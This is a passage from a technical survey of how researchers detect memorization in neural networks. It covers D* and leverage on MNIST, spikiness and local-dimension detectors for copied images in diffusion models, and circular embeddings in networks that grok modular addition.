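Olah tried D* on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Most training images had roughly the same D*, with a few outliers at both ends. The highest values were almost 100 times the typical one and tended to belong to strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to believe that the network had memorized these images, but called the evidence far from conclusive. The average D* is at most 512/60,000, or about 0.0085, and 100 times that is 0.85, so the most extreme digits each occupy almost a whole direction.

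Marius Hobbhahn reproduced the curve on 50,000 of the digits, then varied the setup. Networks that differed only in their random seed ranked the images in much the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.87 for every pair (1 means an identical order, 0 no relation). Wider networks gave higher values, as the budget requires, and networks of similar width ranked the images more similarly. With more training images, the middle of the curve flattened, which would make sense if more of the images were built from common features.

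Hobbhahn also applied D* to the toy model. Small datasets gave high, flat curves, and larger ones gave lower, sloped curves. The difference in height follows from the budget. The change in shape is better evidence, but it makes the MNIST results harder to interpret. In the toy model, a flat curve means the network has memorized everything, but on MNIST, Olah and Hobbhahn interpreted the flat part of the curve as the examples the network had *not* memorized. An outlier in D* can therefore reveal a memorized example only if the network handles most of the others with shared features.

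Hobbhahn searched for the best v numerically instead of using the formula, and warned that an unfinished search gives a curve that looks meaningful but is wrong. One check is that the values should sum to the number of neurons that are ever active. An unfinished search can only underestimate a maximum, so the low end of these curves is the least reliable part. The lowest values were near 0.01 for one seed and 0.0001 for another.

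### Results that count against D*

Hobbhahn found that the training images a network misclassified were spread about evenly over the whole range of D*. If a high D* meant that the network had memorized an image's label, there should be few errors at high D*. One trained network made only 21 errors on its training images, which is a small sample. But networks stopped after a few training steps made many more, and those errors were slightly more common at high D*.

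Weight decay had almost no effect on the curve, and the small change went against Hobbhahn's prediction that more weight decay would flatten it. This is weaker evidence against his prediction than it looks, because D* depends only on how the hidden vectors are arranged. It doesn't measure their overall size, so it can't show that weight decay has shrunk them.

The most serious problem is that training hardly affects the result. The ranking of the images in a network with random weights, which has memorized nothing, was very close to the ranking after training, and the curve barely changed during training. Hobbhahn had no good explanation, but a plausible one is that random weights roughly preserve which images resemble one another, so an odd image gets an odd hidden vector from the start. The effect of preparing the images also suggests that the ranking reflects the images themselves. Olah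 rescaled them all to the same length, and without that step thick digits come out as exceptions because they contain more ink.

### Memorized or merely unusual

Linear regression shows what leverage leaves out. Suppose a linear model predicts a number y from each hidden vector by least squares. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Generalized Leverage Score for Scalable Assessment of Privacy Vulnerability*, describe leverage as the rate at which the prediction for an example moves when its own label moves. It follows that adding example i to the training set changes the prediction for it by

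leverage of i × (label of i − prediction made without i)

The leave-one-out measure of memorization is the product of an example's leverage and how surprising its label is, and D* supplies only the leverage. An oddly drawn 7 has high leverage, but if the model would have called it a 7 without training on it, the label is no surprise and there was nothing to memorize. A mislabeled image among nine lookalikes has a very surprising label, but with ten identical vectors its leverage is 1/10, so the prediction moves only a tenth of the way to the wrong label.

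A deep network can also move the hidden vector itself. That would explain why Feldman and Zhang found almost no memorized examples when they retrained only the last layer. On CIFAR-100 (50,000 training photographs in 100 classes), only 38 photographs scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They conclude that the trained network places memorized examples close to other examples of the same class. An example placed this way would tend to have a low D* in the last layer, however thoroughly the network has memorized it.

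A direct control would show whether D* detects storage or just how odd an image is. One would train many networks with the image and many without it, then compare the image's D* in the two groups, counting its own hidden vector in the sum each time. If the values match, D* reflects how odd the image is. Only a higher value in the networks trained on the image would be evidence that they stored it. Shuffling the labels is a cruder control, which forces the network to memorize without changing how odd the images are.

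Dorseuil and colleagues ran something close to the direct control for a measure related to D*. They used this measure, a version of leverage adapted to classifiers, to predict which examples are vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the training set. They compared it with scores from LiRA, a strong attack based on comparing networks trained with and without the example. On CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with the LiRA score was 0.50 when they computed it from the last layer and 0.51 when they computed it from the whole network.

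In a later version of the work, Dorseuil and colleagues combined leverage with the network's error on the example, much as in the product above, and also scored images the network had never seen. On CIFAR-10, the 5% of unseen images with the highest scores included 78.8% of the most vulnerable 1%, compared with 74.6% for the error alone. The score predicts which examples a network *would* memorize if it trained on them, since unseen images can't have left a trace in the network. Azize and Basu prove a similar result for the release of a simple average in *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, where a point's Mahalanobis distance from the rest of the data determines how well an attacker can detect that it contributed.

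On ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, the combined score identified 18.3% of the most vulnerable examples, while the error alone identified 22.1%. Some of those networks fitted up to 99% of their training set, and the leverage-based ranking was almost the same as the ranking by error. Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the near-perfect fit was the cause, although they also had to approximate the matrix inverse. If they are right, leverage is least useful in the networks that most need a signature, those that fit all their training data.

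### Tests against retraining

MNIST was a poor dataset for finding memorized examples. Feldman and Zhang computed their scores for it too and found that memorization plays a much smaller role there than in CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They found only 35 pairs in MNIST where memorizing one training image clearly helped the network classify one test image, compared with 1,015 in CIFAR-100. They published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so comparing them with D* would need only one trained network.

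Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with related measures in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* They picked 150 CIFAR-100 images and retrained a network without each one in turn. The Feldman–Zhang estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with the resulting scores. The Mahalanobis distance of an image's hidden vector from the rest of its class correlated much less strongly. They trained only one network per omitted image, so these reference scores are noisy, but the noise was the same for every measure they tried.

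A measure that makes more use of labels has done better. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, measure how well the other training examples "cover" a point in the network's output layer. Coverage is close to 1 near those examples and fades to 0 with distance, and isolated examples count for more than crowded ones. They then divide the coverage from the point's own class by the coverage from the whole dataset. A low ratio means the point's neighbors mostly belong to other classes.

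On CIFAR-100, this ratio had a rank correlation of −0.76 with the Feldman–Zhang scores, compared with −0.66 for the margin by which the correct class outscores the others. The agreement was weaker at the extremes, where only 88 of the 500 most memorized images were among the 500 identified by the ratio. The margin identified 18, and chance would give 5. The ratio is informative but would be a weak tool for finding individual memorized examples. Torkamani and colleagues chose the distance scale largely by trial and error, and the correlation ranged from −0.62 to −0.76 depending on that choice.

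The retraining scores can also miss memorized examples that have near-duplicates. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two nearly identical images that resemble nothing else in the dataset. A network may memorize both, but each gets a low score because a network retrained without it can still classify it by learning from the other. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) likewise suggests that Feldman and Zhang's scores miss some duplicated images that networks memorize.

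Networks can also memorize something about an ordinary example. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that memorized a feature found in only one training image. On MNIST, memorization of the feature had a correlation of only 0.43 with self-influence, an estimate of how much training on an image affects the network's prediction for that image. On CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, the networks often memorized the unique feature in images with low self-influence.

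D* has the same problem with duplicates. Identical examples have identical hidden vectors and must split the direction they occupy, so two copies can score at most 1/2 each and ten copies at most 1/10 each. But in Jermyn's experiments with the toy model, the network was more likely to store an example when there were more copies of it.

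## Spiky and balanced representations in image generators

Duplicated training images have a low D*, yet image generators memorize them disproportionately often. Another signature, spikiness, does identify them. It measures how much an image's activity is concentrated in a few hidden units. The main evidence comes from diffusion models, the family of generators that includes Stable Diffusion.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would copy

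A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, each image receives random noise with standard deviation σ, and the network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The loss is lowest when the network outputs the average of all the clean images that could lie behind its input, weighted by how likely each one is. If the only candidates are the training images x₁, …, xₙ, the best output for a noisy input y is

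D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Suppose y lies at distance 1 from one training image and at distance 2 from the only other one. The nearer image gets 82% of the weight when σ = 1 and 99.8% when σ = 0.5. As the noise falls, the output settles on a single training image. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore reproduce its training set. Real models fall short of this optimum. The survey's explanations include the low-dimensional structure of images, the design of the network and limited training time.

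### What the weight columns store

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* analyzes a much smaller network, a denoising autoencoder with one hidden layer:

h = ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

x′ = W₂h

Each column of W₁ has one entry per pixel, so one can view it as a picture. A hidden unit activates when the input has a positive dot product with its column, and then adds the matching column of W₂ to the output. Training uses weight decay and a single fixed noise level.

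The central theorem assumes that the training data form separable clusters. Every example must lie close to its cluster's mean, and the means of any two clusters must be more than 90 degrees apart (their cosine is at most β < 0). An input then activates its own cluster's units, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. Under these conditions, the loss has a local minimum (a setting of the weights that no small change improves) where W₁ equals W₂ and each cluster has its own block of columns. This holds up to an error that shrinks quickly as the noise decreases relative to the gap between clusters.

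What the columns contain depends on the data:

- Few examples: if there are at least as many hidden units as examples, each example can be its own cluster. One column is then a scaled copy of each example, and the leftover columns are zero. A stored image activates almost exactly one unit. Without weight decay, the network returns the image multiplied by |x|²/(|x|² + σ²), which is close to 1 at low noise.
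- Abundant examples: if there are far fewer hidden units than examples, the columns of a block span the main directions of its cluster. Along a direction where the cluster's average squared value is v, the network keeps a share v/(v + σ²) of the input, so it suppresses directions that contain mostly noise. An image spreads its activity over the whole block.
- Duplicates: identical copies form a cluster with only one direction, so a single column stores the image. Well-sampled clusters in the same network still get general directions.

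The earlier toy model fits many examples into two hidden dimensions, arranged in a polygon, whereas here each stored example has its own unit.

The researchers trained such networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. With five training portraits, the columns turned into those portraits, and with 10,000 they turned into general patterns. Given a noisy picture of an unseen face, the memorizing network produced something close to a training portrait, while the generalizing network kept the features of the new face.

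### Limits of the theorem

Separability is a strong assumption because it limits the number of clusters. If n vectors of length 1 all have pairwise cosines of at most β, where β is negative, the squared length of their sum is at most n + n(n − 1)β. A squared length cannot be negative, so n can be at most 1 + 1/|β|. With β = −0.1, there can be at most 11 clusters. Storing 1,000 separate images would require a |β| of about 0.001 or less, which leaves almost no gap between clusters and makes the error bound nearly useless at ordinary noise levels.

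The researchers chose their five portraits because they were clearly separable. When the images overlapped, the memorizing network instead learned something close to a set of perpendicular directions that span the training images. An image stored this way could activate several units, so memorization does not have to produce a single spike.

The theorem also shows only that these minima exist, not that training must reach them. Other minima compute the same function. For example, replacing a column in both W₁ and W₂ with four copies of half its length leaves the output and the weight norm unchanged, but the stored image then activates four units at half the strength. Spikiness therefore depends on how the weights express a function, and it is informative only if training tends to produce the single column. The researchers argue that Adam, a standard training algorithm, does this, and in their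 experiments Adam and two related algorithms all reached that solution.

### Detecting copies by their spikes

To test the idea on full-size generators, the researchers add a little noise to an image, run the model on it without a prompt, and record the activations at one intermediate layer. They measure spikiness by the standard deviation of these activations. For example, if a layer has 50 units and the squared activations add up to 100, the standard deviation is 1.4 when one unit has all the activity, 1.0 when 25 units share it equally, and 0 when all 50 do. The standard deviation also doubles if every activation doubles, so a high value may reflect large activations as well as concentrated ones. However, they found similar separation with other measures, including one that ignores overall size.

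They compared the detector with a method based on local dimension, which Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random memorized image scores higher than a random non-memorized one (0.5 for guessing).

| Model and training data | Images tested (memorized + other) | AUROC, spikiness | AUROC, Ross and colleagues |
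| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, LAION | 500 + 500 | 0.987 | 0.956 |
| Diffusion transformer, ImageNet | 500 + 500 | 0.995 | 0.971 |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 100 + 100 | 0.998 | 0.713 |

Three other baselines require the prompt, so they apply only to Stable Diffusion. The best, by Wen and colleagues, measures how much the prompt changes the model's noise prediction. Its AUROC was 0.986, practically the same as spikiness. The others scored 0.957 and 0.498. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-memorized images, spikiness detected 96.1% of the memorized images in Stable Diffusion, 91.2% in the transformer and 98.4% in EDM.

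The selection of images made the task easier. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, an image counted as memorized if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9, and as non-memorized if it was below 0.5. The test left out the images in between, which would be the hardest to classify. The CIFAR-10 test also used 100 non-memorized images, so a false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to one image.

Some models have spikes unrelated to memorization. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) describes transformers in which a few fixed dimensions have huge activations for every input. In Flux, these are dimensions 154 and 1446. These spikes could hide the ones that reveal a memorized image, so the choice of layer probably matters a great deal.

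An editing experiment suggests that the difference in activity affects the generator's output. The researchers added a direction for a new style to the hidden vectors in Stable Diffusion. As they increased the strength of that direction, ordinary images changed gradually, while memorized ones changed abruptly once the strength passed a threshold.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Ross and colleagues treat the images a generator can produce as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of an image is the dimension of this surface at that point, which is the number of independent ways to change the image slightly without leaving the surface. If a generator can only return an exact copy of an image, the LID at that image is 0. If it can vary the colors of a copied scene but not the layout, the LID is low but above 0. Unlike LID,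 effective dimension describes a whole set of vectors.

According to their manifold memorization hypothesis, a model has memorized an image when its surface includes the image but has too low a dimension there. This can happen in two ways:

- Overfitting-driven memorization: the model's LID is lower than the LID of the true distribution of images.
- Data-driven memorization: the true LID is itself low, and the model reproduces it correctly. A prompt for "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" leaves little freedom, so even a model that fits the data well will reproduce the print.

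Ross and colleagues prove that memorization of duplicates is data-driven. If an image turns up repeatedly in random draws from a distribution, the distribution's LID at that image is 0. Removing the duplicates can stop a model from copying such an image, but making the model generalize better won't. Researchers disagree about whether this copying is a fault. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) does not treat data-driven memorization as undesirable, whereas duplicates are the autoencoder theorem's main example of memorization in realistic data.

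Low LID and spiky activity may be two signs of the same mechanism. In the memorizing autoencoder, an image that activates one unit can move the output only along a single line. The researchers found similar behavior near memorized images in Stable Diffusion, where small changes to the input moved the output almost entirely along the stored image.

In a two-dimensional test, Ross and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 100 points, most of them on a circle and the rest exactly at its center. The model correctly produced copies of the center, but it also overfit by producing near-copies of one isolated point on the circle. Its estimated LID was about 0 in both places, although the true value on the circle is 1. The model's LID alone therefore cannot distinguish correct copying from overfitting.

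They then generated 50,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 models. Memorized images generally had lower LID than others, but the ranges overlapped because pictures with plain backgrounds have low LID whether or not the model has memorized them. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, 86 memorized training images also had low LID estimates compared with 4,251 others. No method could estimate the true LID at that scale, so the result does not show which kind of memorization was involved.

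### Contraction before the first copy

Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization that appear before a model starts copying its training images, in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry*. They studied the score field, which assigns every point in image space an arrow toward more probable images. For an exact denoiser, the arrow at y is (D(y) − y)/σ², where D(y) is the denoised image and σ is the noise level. Around a memorized image, the arrows should point inward. To measure this, the researchers placed a small sphere around an image and averaged how closely the arrows on its surface aligned with the outward direction. The result ranges from −1, when all arrows point straight inward, to 1, when all point straight outward.

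In the training run mentioned earlier, on 1,024 small grayscale CelebA portraits, the reading for training images fell below that for held-out images 25,000 steps before the first copy appeared. Copies exceeded 1% of the output only after another 65,000 steps. With 512, 1,024 and 2,048 portraits, the two readings separated after about the same number of steps per training image, so larger datasets delay the separation in proportion. The loss on held-out images gave an even earlier warning, but using it requires the training history, while contraction can be measured in a single finished model. The contraction signal appears only at low noise levels.

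Verma and colleagues checked that the model had stored images by using cyclic denoising, which repeatedly adds some noise to an image and removes it again. In one model trained on 4,096 portraits, 0.1% of generated images were initially copies of training images. After 500 cycles, more than 30% were. Cycling also recovered training images from models that had produced no copies.

Inward arrows can also surround images that are not in the training set. Early in training on CIFAR-10, 50.9% of cycled images settled on stable pictures, such as stripes or a nearly uniform color, that matched no training image. This share fell to 16.0% and then to 0.98% at later stages. Distinguishing these pictures from memorized images requires the training set or a list of candidate images.

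The advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion v1.4. After 60 cycles, the difference between contraction with and without the prompt had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.990 for the detector by Wen and colleagues, which needs no cycles. At a 1% false alarm rate, cycling found 86.6% of the memorized prompts, and the detector by Wen and colleagues found 83.8%.

### Memorization by region

Memorization fades region by region, according to *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026). The paper's theory treats a diffusion model as a sum of bumps, one centered on each training image. The model can generate images between training images where many bumps overlap, but where a bump stands alone, it can only reproduce that bump's training image.

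In the theory, the training set has P = exp(αN) images in N dimensions. The probability that a random image falls within a fixed distance of a point x is about exp(νN), where ν is negative and depends on x. The expected number of training images near x is then exp((α + ν)N). In high dimensions, this number is enormous if ν is greater than −α and close to zero if ν is less. The theory therefore predicts a sharp boundary between regions where the model generalizes and regions where it memorizes.

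In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the same model produced both copies and new images. Copies were most common around isolated training images, and as the training data grew, copies disappeared first where the images were dense. The shift from copies to new images was gradual, unlike the sharp boundary in the theory, perhaps because real images have a finite number of dimensions. Networks memorized trucks and cars more than airplanes and ships, whose blue backgrounds make them more alike.

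Duplicates need a separate explanation, since they are by definition close to other training images. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, measure both effects with a single quantity, the critical scale. They fix a noise level, apply the denoiser repeatedly to its own output, and check whether the picture stays close to the starting image. The critical scale is the highest noise level at which it does. For an exact denoiser and an image with one neighbor at distance d, it is approximately

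d / √(2 log(1/θ))

where θ is the image's share of the training set. Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, but doubling the number of copies barely changes it.

López Amado and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with duplicated images and another on the same images without duplicates. This comparison is close to the control that D* lacks. Images with at least eight copies had median critical scales of 1.04 to 1.43 in the first model and 0.12 to 0.27 in the second. The higher values were therefore due to the duplication, not to something odd about the images.

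The critical scale rose by a factor of 1.38 between 8 and 800 copies, close to the 1.45 that the formula gives for a dataset of 50,000. It rose at least sevenfold between one copy and eight, where the formula gives an increase of only about 11%. The formula probably underestimates this increase because it describes a denoiser that has memorized everything, whereas this network stored mainly the images it saw often. Images that appeared once scored 0.142, almost the same as held-out images at 0.137.

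The role of neighbors is especially clear with handwritten digits. Merger and Goldt trained a model on a mixture of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and it memorized the digits less because they resembled one another. When López Amado and colleagues added a few colored digits to 10,000 photographs, the critical scale detected digits that appeared only once.

### From known copies to a whole model

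Most tests on Stable Diffusion rely on a list of 500 prompts compiled by Ryan Webster, which *JaRS* (2026) still uses. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found the list unreliable. Only 86 of the prompts are labeled as producing near-identical copies of the matching training image. Some of the others produce a copy only with certain random seeds, or match an image other than the intended one.

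The copying also depends partly on how version 1.4 pads short prompts. It fills the unused space with repeated end markers, which strengthen the part of the prompt representation that triggers copies. Version 2.1 lacks the repeated markers and makes far fewer exact copies. Kim and No add that nobody had yet systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization. A high AUROC on version 1.4 may therefore be weak evidence about them.

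A detector can also do well on the list for the wrong reason. In tests by López Amado and colleagues, Wen and colleagues' measure had an AUROC of 0.999 at separating memorized image–caption pairs from ordinary ones. This fell to 0.606 when the comparison pairs had swapped captions, because the measure had mostly been recognizing captions. Versions of the critical scale scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on this harder comparison.

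Copies may also be rarer in ordinary use than in a balanced test set. Suppose one generated image in 10,000 is a copy. Among a million images, a detector that finds 96% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other images would flag 96 copies and about 10,000 images that are not copies. Most of its flags would be wrong, though it could still narrow down a search.

A model may have stored training images even if its output contains no copies of them. López Amado and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from each of their models with added images and found copies only of images included about eight times or more. But the critical scale also flagged 88.2% of the added colored digits and 25.6% of the added CIFAR-10 photographs that never appeared in the samples, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An isolated image can have a stable place in the model and still be too improbable for ordinary sampling to produce.

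Training data can also influence a model's output without any image being a copy. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on two separate sets of images and found that, during part of training, each model's output moved unusually close to its own training images while its test loss was still improving. A detector tuned on known copies has no examples of such influence to learn from.

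## Circular embeddings in networks that grok

The signatures described so far are traces of stored examples. On modular addition, researchers can look for the generalizing solution itself, because they know its shape. Networks that grok this task usually embed the numbers on circles, which researchers can track through training.

### Modular addition and lookup tables

Modular addition takes two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and returns the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. A network trains on part of the table of all pairs and has to fill in the rest.

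In the original grokking experiments, Power and colleagues represented each number by an arbitrary symbol. The symbols didn't show that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. The network turns each symbol into an embedding, a trainable vector that is the symbol's first hidden vector. For a lookup table, the embeddings only need to differ from one another. Shuffling them among the symbols, with matching changes in the later layers, gives an equally good table. A lookup table has no information about equations missing from it.

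Power and colleagues found the first hint of a circle when they used t-SNE to plot the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. Each number was a point, and lines joining each number to the one 8 higher formed a loop. Such structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. But t-SNE, which keeps neighboring points together, can distort the overall shape, so the plot was suggestive at best.

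### Why a circle gives the right answer for unseen pairs

The circular solution has four steps.

1. Embed a as the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)) on a circle, and b in the same way. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle.
2. Combine the two points with the addition identities, which give the point for a + b:
cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
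sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
3. Score every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score is 1 when c is the correct remainder and lower otherwise.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

When p = 7 and k = 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 lies at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 lies at (−0.90, −0.43). For the sum 5 + 4, the identities give (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine and (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97 for the sine. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2, the correct answer. The sum needs no separate reduction modulo 7, because seven steps around the circle lead back to the start.

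| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Sum for k = 1 and 2 | Sum for k = 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The network can carry out these steps without training on 5 + 4. It needs the positions of 5 and 4, which it can learn from other equations, and the identities hold for every pair.

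Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. With the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, equally weighted, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

### Finding the circles in a trained network

Those five frequencies come from a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained for *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The training set was 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. The network soon fitted these pairs, but it generalized to the rest only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

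The researchers took the embeddings in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of values into waves of different frequencies. If the embeddings were in no particular order, the strength of these waves would be spread over all 56 possible frequencies. In the trained network, almost all of it was in six. The later layers made significant use of only five of those six, so a circle in the embeddings does not prove that the network uses it.

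The formula in step 3, summed over the five key frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues turned these interventions into two measures that they could apply throughout training:

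- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output scores. It is low if the circular solution is good enough by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training set after removing the key frequencies. It stays low if the network has memorized its examples, because a memorizing solution spreads over many frequencies, and rises once the network depends on the circles.

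| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. During that time, the network increasingly used the circles to answer its training examples, but the memorizing weights still interfered with its answers to new ones. The test loss dropped when weight decay removed those weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes this process as shrinking the weight norm while the training loss stays near zero.

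Both measures work only in hindsight, since the key frequencies are not known until training ends. The geometry of the embeddings also changed later than the excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues tracked how unevenly the embeddings' strength was spread over the frequencies, and this unevenness rose sharply only during cleanup. A clean set of circles therefore appeared at about the time of the jump, after the network had begun to change how it computed its answers.

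### Parallelograms

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) measured structure in the embeddings without a Fourier transform. Its toy network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer.

Suppose the task is ordinary addition and the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs. It must then answer 14 for 5 + 9 as well, even if it has never seen that pair. The four embeddings in such a case form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues define the representation quality index as

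RQI = (parallelograms present in the embeddings) / (parallelograms the task allows)

Evenly spaced points on a line have an RQI of 1, and random points have an RQI near 0. Accuracy predicted from the parallelograms closely matched the networks' actual accuracy. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that training on about 40% of the pairs would be enough to force the embeddings onto a line, and trained networks changed at about that percentage.

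When p is odd, a perfect circle has an RQI of 0 even though it solves modular addition. Two different chords share a midpoint only if both pass through the center, and with an odd p no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, so the circle contains no exact parallelograms. Liu and colleagues recognized that distance in the plane can be the wrong measure, because a decoder may give the same answer throughout a wedge of the circle.

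### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that use such wedges. The paper calls the solution that adds angles the clock and the alternative the pizza. Both start with numbers on circles, but the clock has to multiply coordinates, as in step 2 above, whereas the pizza averages the two embeddings, which gives a point inside the circle.

In the example with p = 7, the average of 5 and 4 is (−0.56, −0.70), at an angle halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the answer 2 have their average on the same line through the center. The average of 6 and 3 lies in the same direction but closer in, and the average of 1 and 1 lies on the opposite side. The network can find the answer by checking which line is nearest. The score for a candidate c is

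|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the distance of the average from the center, which is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 6 and 3. Numbers almost opposite each other have an average near the center, where all the lines meet, so a single pizza circle gets many pairs wrong. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this with p = 59 in a transformer whose attention (how much weight each input gets) they fixed in advance. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. A standard transformer reached 100% with three circles.

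Plots of the embeddings look alike in the pizza and clock networks, so Zhong and colleagues used the outputs to tell them apart. One test holds the difference a − b constant and measures how much the score of the correct answer still varies, relative to its total variation. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Some other networks learned modular addition with the numbers on a line or on more complicated curves, so the absence of a circle does not prove that a network has memorized.

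Later work disputes that the two networks use different methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined Zhong and colleagues' models and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both models, the inputs to a group formed a flat disc, as expected from the pizza method, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the pure clock method does not arise in ordinary training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds the same general procedure in both models.

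Even on this view, circular embeddings do not determine what the network does next. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a simple network the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum, it formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. All these networks generalize, so the dispute matters more for explaining how a network adds than for deciding whether it has memorized.

### When the structure appears

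Researchers have since tried several other ways to detect the structure during training.

The simplest measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the numbers lie on circles, the similarity of two embeddings depends only on the difference between the numbers, so a grid of similarities with the numbers in order along both sides shows diagonal bands. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, saw faint bands at epoch 300, when a small network had just fitted its training set for p = 53. The bands were clearer at epoch 450, as test accuracy began to rise. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, no bands formed and the network did not grok. Learning the embeddings seems necessary for grokking in this network, but the experiment does not show that the circles cause it.

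Persistent homology tests for loops without using the order of the numbers. It connects every pair of points closer than a threshold distance, then gradually raises the threshold. Points on a circle first join into a ring, and at larger thresholds, connections across the middle fill the hole. The loop's persistence is the difference between the threshold at which the ring forms and the one at which the hole fills. It is large for a clear ring and small for an accidental one.

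Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, applied this to embeddings for p = 113, 149 and 197. In transformers with p = 197, the highest persistence rose from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalized. Transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, and persistence rose along with test accuracy. With 20% or more shuffled, they did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation between persistence and test accuracy almost disappeared. The rise in persistence also faded, which is stronger evidence than the lost correlation, because test accuracy hardly changed in those runs.

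In the transformers, the shape of the embeddings changed about 1,000 steps after test accuracy did. Tang and colleagues saved the networks only every 500 steps, so this delay is just two checkpoints. In networks without attention, the two changed at about the same time. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also reports a sharp rise in persistence that coincides with grokking.

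In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) measured whether hidden units synchronize, meaning that many of them respond most strongly to the same frequency. On modular multiplication, synchronization came before grokking by an average of 1,960 steps for p = 59, 1,237 for p = 97 and 405 for p = 113.

| Measure | Networks | Timing relative to the jump in test accuracy |
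| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded loss | transformer, addition | starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before |
| Concentration of the embeddings on few frequencies | the same transformer | rises sharply during the jump |
| Bands in cosine similarity | small network without attention, addition | faint about 150 epochs before test accuracy starts to rise, clearer as it does |
| Persistent homology | transformers, addition | about 1,000 steps after |
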